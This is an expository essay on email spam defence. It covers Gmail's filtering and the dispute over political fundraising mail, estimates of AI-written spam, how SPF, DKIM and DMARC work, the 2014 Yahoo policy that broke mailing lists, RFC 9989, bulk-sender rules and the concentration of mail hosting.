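Google had a reason for secrecy about its spam filter. Taylor and colleagues point out that sorting a user's spam folder with the most doubtful cases first would help the user find mistakes, but would also help spammers, who regularly send test messages to see what gets through. They still wanted engineers to be able to explain concisely why the system had classed a message as spam, to build trust and fix faults. Giving senders the same explanations would help legitimate senders, but it would also help spammers.

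Google gives senders some feedback. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders get error codes that help them identify why a message broke the company's rules and how to fix the problem. They can also check their compliance in Postmaster Tools, Google's dashboard for senders. Some providers notify senders of individual complaints as well, but Twilio, whose business includes sending email for other companies, notes that Google does not, because of privacy concerns. Senders can get complaint data from the dashboard instead.

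Gmail's error messages help senders much more with technical faults than with poor scores. A sender that forgot to sign its mail can read the error and fix it. If Gmail accepts a message but puts it in the spam folder because of a poor score, the sending server records only a successful delivery. The sender's main remedy is to improve its mail and hope that some recipients look in the spam folder and click "Not Spam".

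Senders also have little say in the rules. Gamba and colleagues point out that large providers and other companies coordinate their standards in the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, which restricts membership and does not publish its proceedings.

### The dispute over political mail

Gmail's scores depend partly on what recipients click, so its filters can treat two groups of senders differently without anyone intending it. American political campaigns have complained about this more loudly and more successfully than most senders.

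In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University studied how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filtered campaign email during the 2020 US elections. They used more than a hundred accounts to subscribe to mail from a large number of presidential, Senate and House candidates, and compared how the filters treated candidates of the left and the right. They also examined whether reading messages or marking them as spam changed the results. They found political biases, but the services did not all favour the same side.

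A difference of this kind affects senders in the same way whatever its cause, but it does not show what caused it. If one party's campaigns buy more address lists or send more appeals, they will collect more complaints, and a reputation system will rate them lower even if it has no information about their politics. The recipients' politics could also affect what they report as spam.

In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, accusing it of "throttling" the committee's mail because of its political views. Google denied this. Horne (2026) reports in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* that the case was dismissed. The FEC also rejected a complaint that Google had in effect helped the Democrats by filtering out more Republican fundraising mail.

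In July 2022 Google asked the FEC to approve a pilot programme that would exempt candidate and party committees' mail from Gmail's spam filters. According to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*, the pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023.

Complaints resumed in 2025, when the consulting firm Targeted Victory told Google on 30 June that Gmail was labelling fundraising emails from WinRed, a Republican donation platform, as spam. According to Barrabi (2026), in the New York Post report *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, on 15 September Google stopped using a popular blocklist that had wrongly flagged the messages. Although Google had some of the best data of any email provider, it still relied on an outside blocklist, which could harm even a politically connected sender for eleven weeks.

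The $117 million in Barrabi's headline comes from a July 2026 study by the university researchers Cameron Ellis (Iowa) and Lars Powell (Alabama). They found that first-time donations through WinRed were 75 per cent below normal between those two dates across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. An earlier drop of 83 per cent, from February to April 2025, affected only Outlook. Republicans lost an estimated 142,126 first-time donations over the two periods.

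That is about $820 for each missing donation, a lot for a first gift, so the total depends heavily on how the researchers valued a lost donor. The simultaneous fall on all three services could have come from a shared blocklist or from a change in the mail itself. A drop on one party's platform does not show that the filters treated its mail worse than similar mail from the other party.

In August 2026 Google announced the Gmail Verified Sender Program, a permanent successor to the pilot. The program started on 8 September. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) lists the conditions. Senders must register with the FEC or a state or local election authority and pass identity and background checks by Campaign Verify, a non-profit organisation. They must also keep spam reports from users below 0.3 per cent of their messages over 14 days, so a campaign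 that sends a million messages in that time can receive almost 3,000 complaints. Google can suspend senders that break the rules, and their mail then goes through the normal filters again.

People disagree about how much the programme does. Greenwood and Horne describe it as a way past the usual filtering, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected it to help campaigns raise millions of dollars more before the midterm elections. But Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from the campaign-software firm NGP VAN, says that the programme is not an allowlist and does not bypass the filters. A Google spokesperson said it would connect people with "the emails they want to receive" while keeping them in control of their inboxes.

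After years of lawsuits and complaints to regulators, political committees obtained published criteria, a way to prove who they are and a known limit on spam complaints. A village choir that has trouble reaching Gmail users has little chance of getting the same. MIT had a similar advantage over small companies when it wanted to get off the ORBS blocklist in the 1990s.

### How much spam AI writes

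Language models can now write advertisements and scams that read like ordinary mail, which Graham thought would be difficult for spammers. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how often this happens, using unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email. The researchers assumed that people had written nearly all the messages sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a detector flagged any of these as machine-written, they counted it as a false positive, which helped them work out how far to trust the detector on later mail. By April 2025, AI had written about 51 per cent of the spam and 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages, according to the team's write-up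 on SmarterMSP, a site for IT service companies. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague, often to get a payment. The researchers regarded these estimates as conservative.

The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and the attackers seemed to be testing which wording got past filters and attracted the most clicks. But the AI-written messages conveyed no more urgency, which suggests that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the wording of their existing tactics.

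Newer figures are harder to interpret. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing (mail that tries to trick people into giving away passwords or money), cites an estimate of 82 per cent from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. That estimate covers only phishing, so it does not contradict the 51 per cent for spam in general. Hoxhunt, another security company, saw AI-generated phishing surge in December 2025, according to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*. Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, but models are much better and cheaper than in April 2025, so AI probably now writes well over half of spam.

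### When wording costs nothing to vary

Graham called the message the Achilles heel of spammers, because they can change everything else but still have to deliver a sales pitch. If AI can reword the pitch endlessly at almost no cost, filters probably have to rely more on the sender's identity and past behaviour.

Graham's formula shows why this is plausible. He expected the spam of the future to be a casual line with a link, and admitted that the verdict would then depend on the link. If a spammer uses a new link and words that the filter has never seen, the filter gives each a spam probability of 0.4. Fifteen of these combine to give the message a spam probability of only about 0.2 per cent. Graham's filter treats unfamiliar things as innocent, while a reputation system tends to treat them as suspicious. He advised against filtering mail from unknown addresses more strictly, because an old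 friend might have a new address.

A weaker text filter hurts unknown senders more than known ones, as the invented numbers in the earlier table illustrate. If a message from an unknown sender passed the original filter, the chance that it was spam was only about 8 per cent, so a legitimate stranger could get mail delivered by writing an innocent message. Suppose AI-written spam makes the filter worse, so that it flags only 80 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 20 per cent of wanted mail. A message from an unknown sender that passes now has a 69 per cent chance of being spam, while for senders with a good record the chance is still only about 0.3 per cent. The receiver can go on trusting the senders it knows, but a polite and sensible message is no longer good evidence that a stranger is legitimate.

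There are two good reasons to doubt that things have gone that far. First, a reworded message still has to ask for something, such as a payment or a click, and modern filters can look at more than individual words. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready* (2026), Asaf Cidon, who worked on the Barracuda study, said that polished English had probably helped criminals evade filters, but that models trained on both a message's text and its technical data can spot phishing effectively. Second, Barracuda had caught the AI-written messages in the study, although this doesn't show how many others got through.

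Sender reputation has weaknesses too. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes attacks that vary so much that defenders rarely see the same file or address twice, which makes blocklists less useful. In 2025, 18 per cent of the malicious emails it covers were simple conversations that tried to get a reply, often without a link to check. A message sent from a colleague's hacked mailbox also comes from an account with an excellent reputation.

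Attackers also find some things hard to change. The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204% as firms face a malicious email every 19 seconds* summarises a report by the security company Cofense, which found that 76 per cent of the links that started infections in 2025 were unique, but that attackers reused much of the infrastructure behind them. A provider that receives many campaigns can more easily notice this reuse than a server that receives one or two.

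The argument is therefore strongest for bulk spam from unfamiliar domains, though even there AI only added to an existing trend, since Gmail was sorting much of its mail by reputation 16 years before ChatGPT. The argument is weaker for targeted fraud, which reaches too few people to generate many complaints. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers searched the web for the email addresses of 7,700 participants and had a model use the results to write to each of them. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, and personalising the messages cost very little. Graham had expected spammers to struggle to make a message look like the recipient's ordinary mail.

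The best evidence against such a message may be that the recipient has never corresponded with the sender. Graham suggested keeping a list of every address a user had ever written to, which a server with fifty users can do as well as Gmail can. But the list doesn't help a stranger who has a good reason to write.

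## DMARC and the sender rules of Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook

Gmail's reputation scores of 2006 depended partly on guesses about which domain had sent a message. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, now make the sending domain much easier to identify. For each standard, a domain's owner publishes a DNS record that any receiver can look up. Publishing these records was voluntary for years, but Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook now require large senders to do it.

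### SPF

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. The owner of bar.com might publish this line of text under the domain's name:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.25 include:newsletters.example -all`

The opening marks the line as an SPF record. The `ip4` part allows the server at 192.0.2.25, and the `include` part allows any servers that newsletters.example lists, perhaps because that company sends bar.com's newsletter. The `-all` at the end makes every other server fail the check.

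When a server connects to foo.com and gives an address at bar.com in the MAIL FROM command, foo.com looks up this record and checks whether the server's IP address is on the list. It can do this before receiving any of the message.

SPF checks the address on the envelope, which Jones normally doesn't see. A forger can put a different domain there, publish a valid SPF record for that domain, and still write smith@bar.com in the From line. SPF also fails for legitimate forwarded mail. If Jones has an old university address that forwards mail to foo.com, Smith's message arrives from the university's server, which is not on bar.com's list.

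Many owners have also published extremely broad records that authorize large ranges of addresses, as Herr and Levine (2026) warn in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current DMARC standard. A spammer who gets hold of a server in one of those ranges can pass the check.

### DKIM

In DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server digitally signs messages with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the DNS. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Some web crawlers now identify themselves to websites in a similar way.

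A shortened version of the signature on Smith's message might look like this:

`DKIM-Signature: a=rsa-sha256; d=bar.com; s=key1; h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...`

The `d` tag names the signing domain, and `s` names the key, since a domain can have several. The `h` tag lists the header lines that the signature covers. The `bh` tag holds a hash of the body, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text, and `b` holds the signature itself. The receiver finds the public key in a record at key1._domainkey.bar.com:

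`v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=...`

The last part is the key, a long string of characters. The receiver computes the hash again and uses the key to check the signature. If anybody has changed the body or one of the listed header lines, the check fails.

A real example is *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue* (Herr, 2024), an email that Todd Herr sent to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body where engineers write internet standards. The email's signature contains d=valimail.com and s=google2048, so the public key was at google2048._domainkey.valimail.com. The IETF's server recorded that the signature passed.

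DKIM signatures usually survive simple forwarding, as when the university in the earlier example passes on Smith's message unchanged. But a valid signature shows only that the signing domain takes some responsibility for the message. A forger can sign a message with their own domain, just as they can publish a valid SPF record for it.

### DMARC and alignment

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) connects these checks to the address that people see. The owner of bar.com publishes a record at _dmarc.bar.com:

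`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bar.com`

The `p` tag is the policy, which states how the owner regards mail that fails. It has three possible values:

- `none`: the owner expresses no preference.
- `quarantine`: the owner considers the message suspicious, so a receiver might put it in the spam folder.
- `reject`: the owner considers the failure a clear sign that the message misuses the domain.

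The `rua` tag gives an address where receivers can send regular summaries of mail that used the domain. Herr and Levine advise owners to start with `none` and read these reports, because it is easy to forget a server or outside company that sends mail for the domain.

A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches, or aligns with, the one in the From line. Under the default, relaxed mode, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, so news.bar.com aligns with bar.com. Under strict mode they must be identical. Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed mode sufficient.

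The receiver must be able to tell which part of a domain name identifies the organisation, or any two domains ending in .co.uk would align. Receivers used to consult a list of endings like .co.uk. Under the 2026 standard, they look for DMARC records at each level of the name, making at most eight lookups.

The table traces two messages to Jones, a genuine one from Smith and a forgery sent using the invented domain forger.example, which has its own valid SPF and DKIM records.

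| | Genuine message | Forged message |
|---|---|---|
| From line | smith@bar.com | smith@bar.com |
| Sending server | 192.0.2.25 | 203.0.113.9 |
| Envelope address | smith@bar.com | info@forger.example |
| SPF | Pass for bar.com | Pass for forger.example |
| DKIM | Pass for bar.com | Pass for forger.example |
| Aligned with the From line | Yes | No |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail |

If the forger puts bar.com on the envelope instead, SPF fails because 203.0.113.9 is not on bar.com's list. The forger also cannot sign for bar.com without bar.com's private key. Since the policy is `reject`, foo.com may refuse the message with a code such as 550 and mention DMARC in the explanation, which helps an honest sender find the fault.

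Smith's message still goes through the ordinary spam filters, because a DMARC pass shows only that bar.com authorised the use of its name. DMARC does not stop look-alike domains such as bar-payments.com, or messages that show Smith's name next to another address. A spammer can also buy a new domain and set up all three records correctly.

### Why mailing lists fail the checks

A mailing list is an address that forwards every message it receives to all subscribers. Suppose Smith posts to a gardening list at gardeners.example, and Jones subscribes to it. The list server adds "[Gardeners]" to the subject and a footer with unsubscribe instructions. It also puts its own address on the envelope so it receives the error reports. It leaves Smith's address in the From line, since Smith wrote the message.

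When the message reaches foo.com, SPF passes for gardeners.example, but that domain doesn't match the From line. Smith's DKIM signature fails because the subject and body have changed. With no aligned pass, the message fails DMARC, like the forged one in the table.

The mailing list has done nothing wrong, as John Levine pointed out in *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* (2014), an IETF mailing list post. Levine thought DMARC worked very well for bulk mail that companies send themselves. A bank that mails its customers directly can publish `reject` with little trouble. According to a participant on the NANOG mailing list (2014), early drafts of DMARC contained the word "transactional", which describes mail such as receipts and account notices. But ordinary people use their addresses in many other ways.

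### Yahoo's policy of April 2014

In spring 2014, criminals used secretly collected data on who knew whom to send phishing messages to millions of people, posing as friends who had Yahoo accounts. *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015), on the DMARC group's website, says that Yahoo responded in early April by changing its DMARC policy to `reject`. A Yahoo executive wrote that this nearly stopped the forgeries overnight. AOL had a similar problem and made the same change later that month, with the same result.

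Yahoo gave no advance notice. Levine noticed the change after a member of a church mailing list posted from a Yahoo account and the list received many refusals from Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself.

Subscribers who had never used Yahoo could also lose their list subscriptions. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) gives the example of Alice, who posts from a Yahoo address to a list that Bob reads at Gmail. Gmail follows Yahoo's policy and refuses Bob's copy. The list server then treats Bob's address as invalid and unsubscribes him.

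Miles Fidelman ran about two dozen small mailing lists for parents' associations, churches and neighbourhood groups. In *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (Fidelman, 2014), posted on 12 April, Fidelman reported that about a third of the addresses on almost every list were refusing mail from Yahoo users. Yahoo's support staff did not know what was happening. Unlike Levine, Fidelman found that Gmail was not yet following the policy, and expected the problem to get much worse if it did.

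Yahoo knew about the damage. In a statement quoted on the NANOG mailing list, it said that about 30,000 email sending services were affected and that the necessary changes were not very difficult. In the NANOG thread *Yahoo DMARC breakage* (Popovitch, 2014), Elizabeth Zwicky of Yahoo acknowledged that the company had broken significant uses of email. Crocker, an editor of the DKIM standard, called the change an informed corporate choice and declined to say whether it was the right one.

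Spam Resource's *Yahoo DMARC policy* (2014) defended Yahoo, arguing that a domain's owner may do as it likes with the domain and that discussion lists carry very little mail compared with spam. Levine accepted that Yahoo could stop offering a general-purpose mail service, but wanted a warning so that lists could first remove yahoo.com addresses. Some people suspected Yahoo of favouring its own list service, Yahoo Groups, but Virus Bulletin thought it more likely that too few customers used lists for Yahoo to care.

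Levine suggested that lists stop Yahoo users from posting, and that Yahoo users find another mail provider. Most list operators eventually changed the From line instead, as another NANOG participant had proposed within days. A post from Levine would then appear as "John Levine" with the address nanog@nanog.org. The From line now has the list's domain, so the message can pass DMARC.

Other lists turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, which lets the server work out the original address and forward private replies. According to Herr and Levine, all mailing list software had adopted some workaround of this kind by 2026. Operators accept these workarounds, although they are far from ideal. Readers can no longer rely on the From line, which DMARC was meant to protect, to show the author's real address.

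### ARC, the repair that did not spread

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to let lists leave the From line unchanged. Work on it began in 2015, and the IETF published it as an experiment in 2019. With ARC, the gardening list would first check Smith's message and record that it had passed DKIM for bar.com. It would then change the message, sign the record, and send both on. When foo.com found that Smith's signature no longer worked, it could read the list's record and see that the message had been genuine when the list received it.

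This works only if foo.com trusts the list. The signature shows who made the record, but a spammer can also set up a server that attaches a signed record to a forged message.

Adams and Levine (2026) call for an end to the ARC experiment in their draft *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*. They explain that receivers would have needed a reputation score for every server that forwards mail. There are a great many of these servers, they change all the time, and in ten years nobody managed to build a scoring system for the whole internet. Receivers that checked ARC records mostly kept a fixed list of trusted forwarders. ARC also did not show what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver could not tell a harmless footer from a new link.

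Seth Blank, a co-chair of the working group writing as an individual, objected that Google and Microsoft had strongly adopted ARC and found it useful. He wanted them to share data on its effects before the IETF retired it (Blank, 2026). Google's pages partly support his objection, since in March 2026 Google still required ARC headers on forwarded and mailing list messages. By August it had removed that requirement from the pages.

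The two positions are compatible if ARC helped the largest providers and almost nobody else. A company that receives mail from a forwarder every day has the data to judge it, while a small server has little data. The IETF restarted the working group solely to retire ARC, and the group's charter, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*, states that ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact".

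Engineers now hope to solve the problem with DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM. Servers would sign the source and destination of each message, and the design would include some of ARC's ideas. Herr (2026), in *DKIM2 Best Practices*, describes it as a remedy for failures when messages pass through forwarders and lists. DKIM2 was still a draft in July 2026, according to *DMARCbis, RFC 9989 and the DNS Tree Walk* (2026).

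### The settlement in RFC 9989

In May 2026 the IETF published the revised DMARC standard as RFC 9989, with Herr and Levine as editors. It contains two main rules about `reject` policies:

- Receivers must not refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is `reject`. They should also consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns or the content of the message. Without such evidence, they must treat the policy as `quarantine`.
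- Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish `reject`. If they want to anyway, they should first spend at least a month on `none` and an equally long period on `quarantine`, and compare the results. They should also warn users that taking part in lists may become harder.

In IETF documents, "must not" is an absolute ban, while "should not" allows exceptions for good reasons. The working group argued about which to use for general-purpose domains. In February 2024 Herr noticed that the draft used both and proposed "should not", which the final text uses. The standard is still inconsistent about receivers. One passage says they "should not" refuse mail solely because of the policy, and two others say "must not".

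RFC 9989 also requires domains with a `reject` policy to sign their mail with DKIM, because SPF fails when somebody forwards a message.

The editors did not expect receivers or domain owners to follow the advice. They write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations think about how their policy affects users, and that the document is unlikely to change this. Gmail seems to follow the advice only in part. According to Google, DMARC is one of several factors in its decisions, but Gmail typically handles failing messages as the sending domain's policy requests.

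### The rules for bulk senders

Herr and Levine left receivers free to decide what to do with mail from domains that have no DMARC record. Google decided to require one from large senders. It announced rules in October 2023, in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, starting in February 2024. Yahoo supported the rules and adopted a policy that MediaPost called identical. A Google product lead said in a webinar that threats were increasing and that generative AI would speed this up.

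Yahoo did not set the same numerical threshold. According to Mailgun, a company that sends email for others, Yahoo representative Marcel Becker said that any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

Gmail's bulk senders must do the following:

- Set up both SPF and DKIM, and make at least one of them align with the From line.
- Publish a DMARC record, for which `p=none` is enough.
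- Use a server whose name and address match in the DNS, and encrypt the connection.
- Offer a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing messages, and act on requests within 48 hours.
- Keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent, and never let it reach 0.3 per cent.

The last rule concerns whether people want the mail, which SPF, DKIM and DMARC do not check. Google calculates each sender's spam rate daily. Rates above 0.1 per cent hurt delivery, and rates of 0.3 per cent or more hurt it further. A sender above 0.3 per cent is also ineligible for "mitigation", Google's term for help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below that limit for seven consecutive days.

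A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, even if it later sends much less. Google counts subdomains together, so 2,500 messages from a shop's main domain and 2,500 from its promotions subdomain add up to 5,000. Suppose a college emails 5,000 former students at Gmail addresses to announce its centenary, and afterwards sends about 300 messages a day. One spam report in a day is then a rate of 0.33 per cent, which is above the limit. Google's guidance does not mention a minimum number of messages for the calculation, although its systems may allow for small numbers.

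Google enforced the rules in stages. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors, which let the sending server try again. In April it began rejecting some mail that broke the rules. It said that the DMARC and unsubscribe rules would apply no earlier than June. In November 2025 it announced more temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) took this to mean that enforcement had previously been piecemeal, since the requirements had not changed.

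Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with similar rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer addresses. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that Microsoft began rejecting non-compliant mail that day. Microsoft's own notice said that such mail would first go to the junk folder, with rejection following "shortly". Microsoft now rejects it, and its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error that senders receive. The page lists SPF, DKIM and DMARC as requirements but gives no limit on spam reports.

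Google's rules do not cover messages to the business accounts of its Workspace customers. Small senders are also exempt from most of the bulk rules, though Google has required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail since 2022. But Google offers mitigation only to bulk senders that meet every requirement. A village choir with 80 members is not a bulk sender, so it cannot get that help however carefully it sets up its mail.

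### What the rules achieved

Google reported that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75 per cent after its 2022 rule. For the 2024 rules, Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats figures that Google gave to Forbes, including a 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and a 50 per cent rise in the number of bulk senders following best practices. Valimail sells authentication services, so it benefits from good news about them, but the figures are plausible because Google can refuse mail that fails authentication.

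The falls do not measure how much less spam people received. The count drops when a legitimate sender sets up SPF, when Gmail blocks a forgery, when a small organisation gives up sending mail, or when a spammer starts signing messages. For comparison, Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. That is about 5.5 trillion a year, so 265 billion is equivalent to about 5 per cent of the total.

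Domain counts are less encouraging. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found DMARC records at 458,467 of the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026. Only 46.9 per cent of these domains enforced DMARC, meaning their policy was `quarantine` or `reject` for all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days.

The most common record, at 58,064 domains, was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. Another 32,682 domains had the same text without the final semicolon. Together, these make up about a fifth of all the records. Neither version includes a reporting address, so the owners do not get the summaries that would help them move to a stricter policy. Microsoft's page on its rejection error gives this text as its example of a DMARC record.

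Berezin concluded that the 2024 rules got many domain owners to publish a DMARC record, but that a large number did not go on to enforce a policy. This is a fair criticism, since Google and Microsoft could have required more. But 100 per cent enforcement would not be a good target, because RFC 9989 advises against `reject` for many domains with ordinary users, and some owners are still testing their settings.

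Under a `none` policy, a provider can still use SPF and DKIM to match a message to a domain's reputation. Gmail used them this way in 2006. The rules therefore did more to help large receivers judge senders than to stop people from forging other domains.

Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for family members, explained in a comment on Berezin's article why a small operator might stay at `none`. Google usually put Kamath's mail in the spam folder, and Hotmail claimed that the server was on a blocklist. Kamath feared that a stricter policy would make this worse, and did not have time to process the reports. Berezin replied that `quarantine` was safer than it seemed for properly aligned mail, and recommended free software that reads the reports. Setting up the records takes little work for a competent administrator, but it takes roughly as much for ten users as for ten thousand.

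### Who wrote the rules

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Original DMARC specification | A group that large companies, including Google, Yahoo, Facebook and PayPal, set up in 2012 | Others could comment, but the group kept control |
| Yahoo's `reject` policy, 2014 | Yahoo | Nobody outside Yahoo had advance notice |
| RFC 9989, 2026 | An IETF working group | Anyone who joined its mailing list |
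| Bulk sender rules, 2024 | Google and Yahoo | Senders had about four months' notice, but no vote |
| Outlook's rules, 2025 | Microsoft | Senders had no vote |

Fidelman complained in 2014 that a tiny number of people at very large companies had written DMARC and ignored the operators of mailing lists. Fidelman also thought they were presenting it as if the IETF had approved it. A participant on the NANOG mailing list wrote that the developers had not wanted to give the IETF control. The IETF later confirmed that the original specification came out through a separate channel for independent submissions. The IETF's own working group began in 2014 and finished the main text of the replacement in 2025.

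Each receiver decided whether to follow Yahoo's policy, so Yahoo did not force anyone to refuse the mail its users sent through lists. David Post had defended the early blocklists with the same argument, that everyone who used them chose to. But Bob, who lost a subscription, had no part in Yahoo's decision or Gmail's. The few companies that published or followed the policy had enough users between them to make lists everywhere change how they worked.

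The IETF listened much more to list operators, and Levine, who had complained about Yahoo's change, went on to co-edit the standard that advises against it. However, the IETF cannot penalise anyone who ignores its standards, whereas Google can refuse a sender's mail, so Google's rules changed senders' behaviour much faster.

In some respects, Google's rules are better for senders than a secret reputation score. They are public and include numerical limits, and the error codes identify many faults. Google also points out that the rules rely on open standards, so work a sender does for Gmail helps with other receivers. But Google can change the rules by editing a help page, as it did with the sentence about ARC. It expects to eventually require both SPF and DKIM to align with the From line, and a sender outside the large companies' private working group will have little influence over when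 that happens.

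## How concentrated email has become, and how much spam defence caused it

Google can make rules for the world's bulk senders because so many of their recipients use Gmail. Only mailbox providers know how many mailboxes they hold, so outside researchers count domains instead. MX records are public, so anyone can look up millions of them to see which companies receive each domain's mail.

### Counting domains

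Liu and colleagues tracked 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from June 2017 to June 2021. The five largest companies received the mail of 40.1 per cent of these domains at the start and 49.0 per cent at the end. Google's share rose from 26.2 to 28.5 per cent and Microsoft's from 7.9 to 10.8 per cent. The other three were Yandex, a Russian provider, and Proofpoint and Mimecast, which filter mail before passing it to the customer's own server or mailbox provider. The share of domains hosting their own mail fell from 11.7 to 7.9 per cent.

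Berezin scans the million most popular domains every day, and about 659,000 of them publish MX records. In July 2026, Google received mail for 21.8 per cent of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8 per cent, or 38.6 per cent together. Proofpoint came next with 1.9 per cent. The share of domains hosting their own mail fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4 per cent in 2026.

*State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) covered 30.3 million domains, going far beyond the popular ones. Google had 12.0 per cent of them and Microsoft had 9.6 per cent. The web hosting company GoDaddy resells Microsoft's service to another 4.5 per cent, and including those domains would bring Google and Microsoft's combined share to about 26 per cent.

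Two older counts give similar or slightly higher figures. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (Ruohonen, 2020) found that about 24 per cent of 2.1 million domains had at least one MX record pointing to Google or Microsoft. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) used records of DNS lookups from around the world, covering about 65 million domains.

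| Domains counted | Date | Google and Microsoft together |
|---|---|---|
| 93,538 that stayed popular for four years | June 2021 | 39.3% |
| 659,000 of the most popular million | July 2026 | 38.6% |
| 2.1 million | November 2019 | about 24% |
| 30.3 million, popular or not | May 2026 | 21.6% |
| About 65 million, popular or not | November 2020 | 20.0% |

### Why the counts disagree

Most of the difference comes from the choice of domains. Rob thinks the likely reason for the low figure is that most domains belong to small business sites, whose owners use the mailbox that came with their web hosting. German hosting companies alone receive mail for more than 8 per cent of the domains in that count. The count also includes domains that nobody really uses, and a company that runs placeholder pages for such domains ranks eighth. Popular domains more often belong to organisations with staff, who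 need office software as well as email.

Drawing a trend line through the table is therefore risky. Berezin compared 24 per cent in 2019 with 38.6 per cent in 2026 and got a rise of about two points a year. But Liu and colleagues had already found 34.1 per cent in 2017, in a sample that favoured established sites. Within that fixed sample, the figure rose more slowly, by about 1.3 points a year.

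Estimates of self-hosting differ even more, because researchers define it differently. Berezin's scan compares the name in the MX record with about 310 patterns that belong to known providers. Such a scan would count the University of California, San Diego, as self-hosted, because its record names inbound.ucsd.edu although Proofpoint runs the machine. Berezin acknowledges this limitation. Many web hosts also give customers a record such as mx.foo.com by default.

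Liu and colleagues used data from scans that had connected to the mail servers. They first looked at a server's security certificate, then at the name in its greeting, and used the MX record only if both failed. In one test they took 200 random .com domains with unusual MX records and worked out by hand who ran the mail. The MX record alone was right for only 40 per cent of the domains, while the fuller method was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

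The self-hosted category in Berezin's scan is also vague. *The State of Email Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a January snapshot from the same project, lists 25.9 per cent of domains as unknown and 24 per cent as using generic shared hosting. Google and Microsoft account for 38 per cent, which leaves about 12 per cent for everyone else. The 22.4 per cent that Berezin counted as self-hosted in July must therefore include many domains that the January analysis could not classify.

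Liu and colleagues, by contrast, undercounted self-hosting, because they counted a domain as self-hosted only if the server carried that domain's own name. If a family keeps ten domains on one server, nine of them look like customers of the tenth. The true level of self-hosting among popular domains probably lies between the two estimates. The decline seems real, because both methods show it at similar rates, about 9 per cent a year in one case and 7 per cent in the other. However, Berezin had to switch to a different list of popular domains in 2022, which may have affected the second figure.

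Counts of MX records miss some of Google's and Microsoft's customers, because they credit a domain that sends its incoming mail through a filtering company to that company. *Unfiltered* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 to 17 per cent of .edu domains and popular .com domains sent their incoming mail to one of 15 filtering companies first. Of these, about three quarters of the .edu domains and two thirds of the .com domains were using Google, Microsoft or Zoho, a smaller provider.

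On the sending side, DMARCguard's *SPF Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 3.08 million domains with SPF records, 19.6 per cent named Microsoft and 13.6 per cent named Google. Microsoft trails Google in the MX counts, perhaps because more of its customers route incoming mail through a filtering company first.

These figures count domains, not mailboxes, so a bakery with one address has the same weight as a university with 40,000, and gmail.com counts once despite its hundreds of millions of personal accounts. Senders care about the share of recipients, and for those who write to the general public, the two companies' share is probably higher than any figure in the table.

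### The burden of running a server

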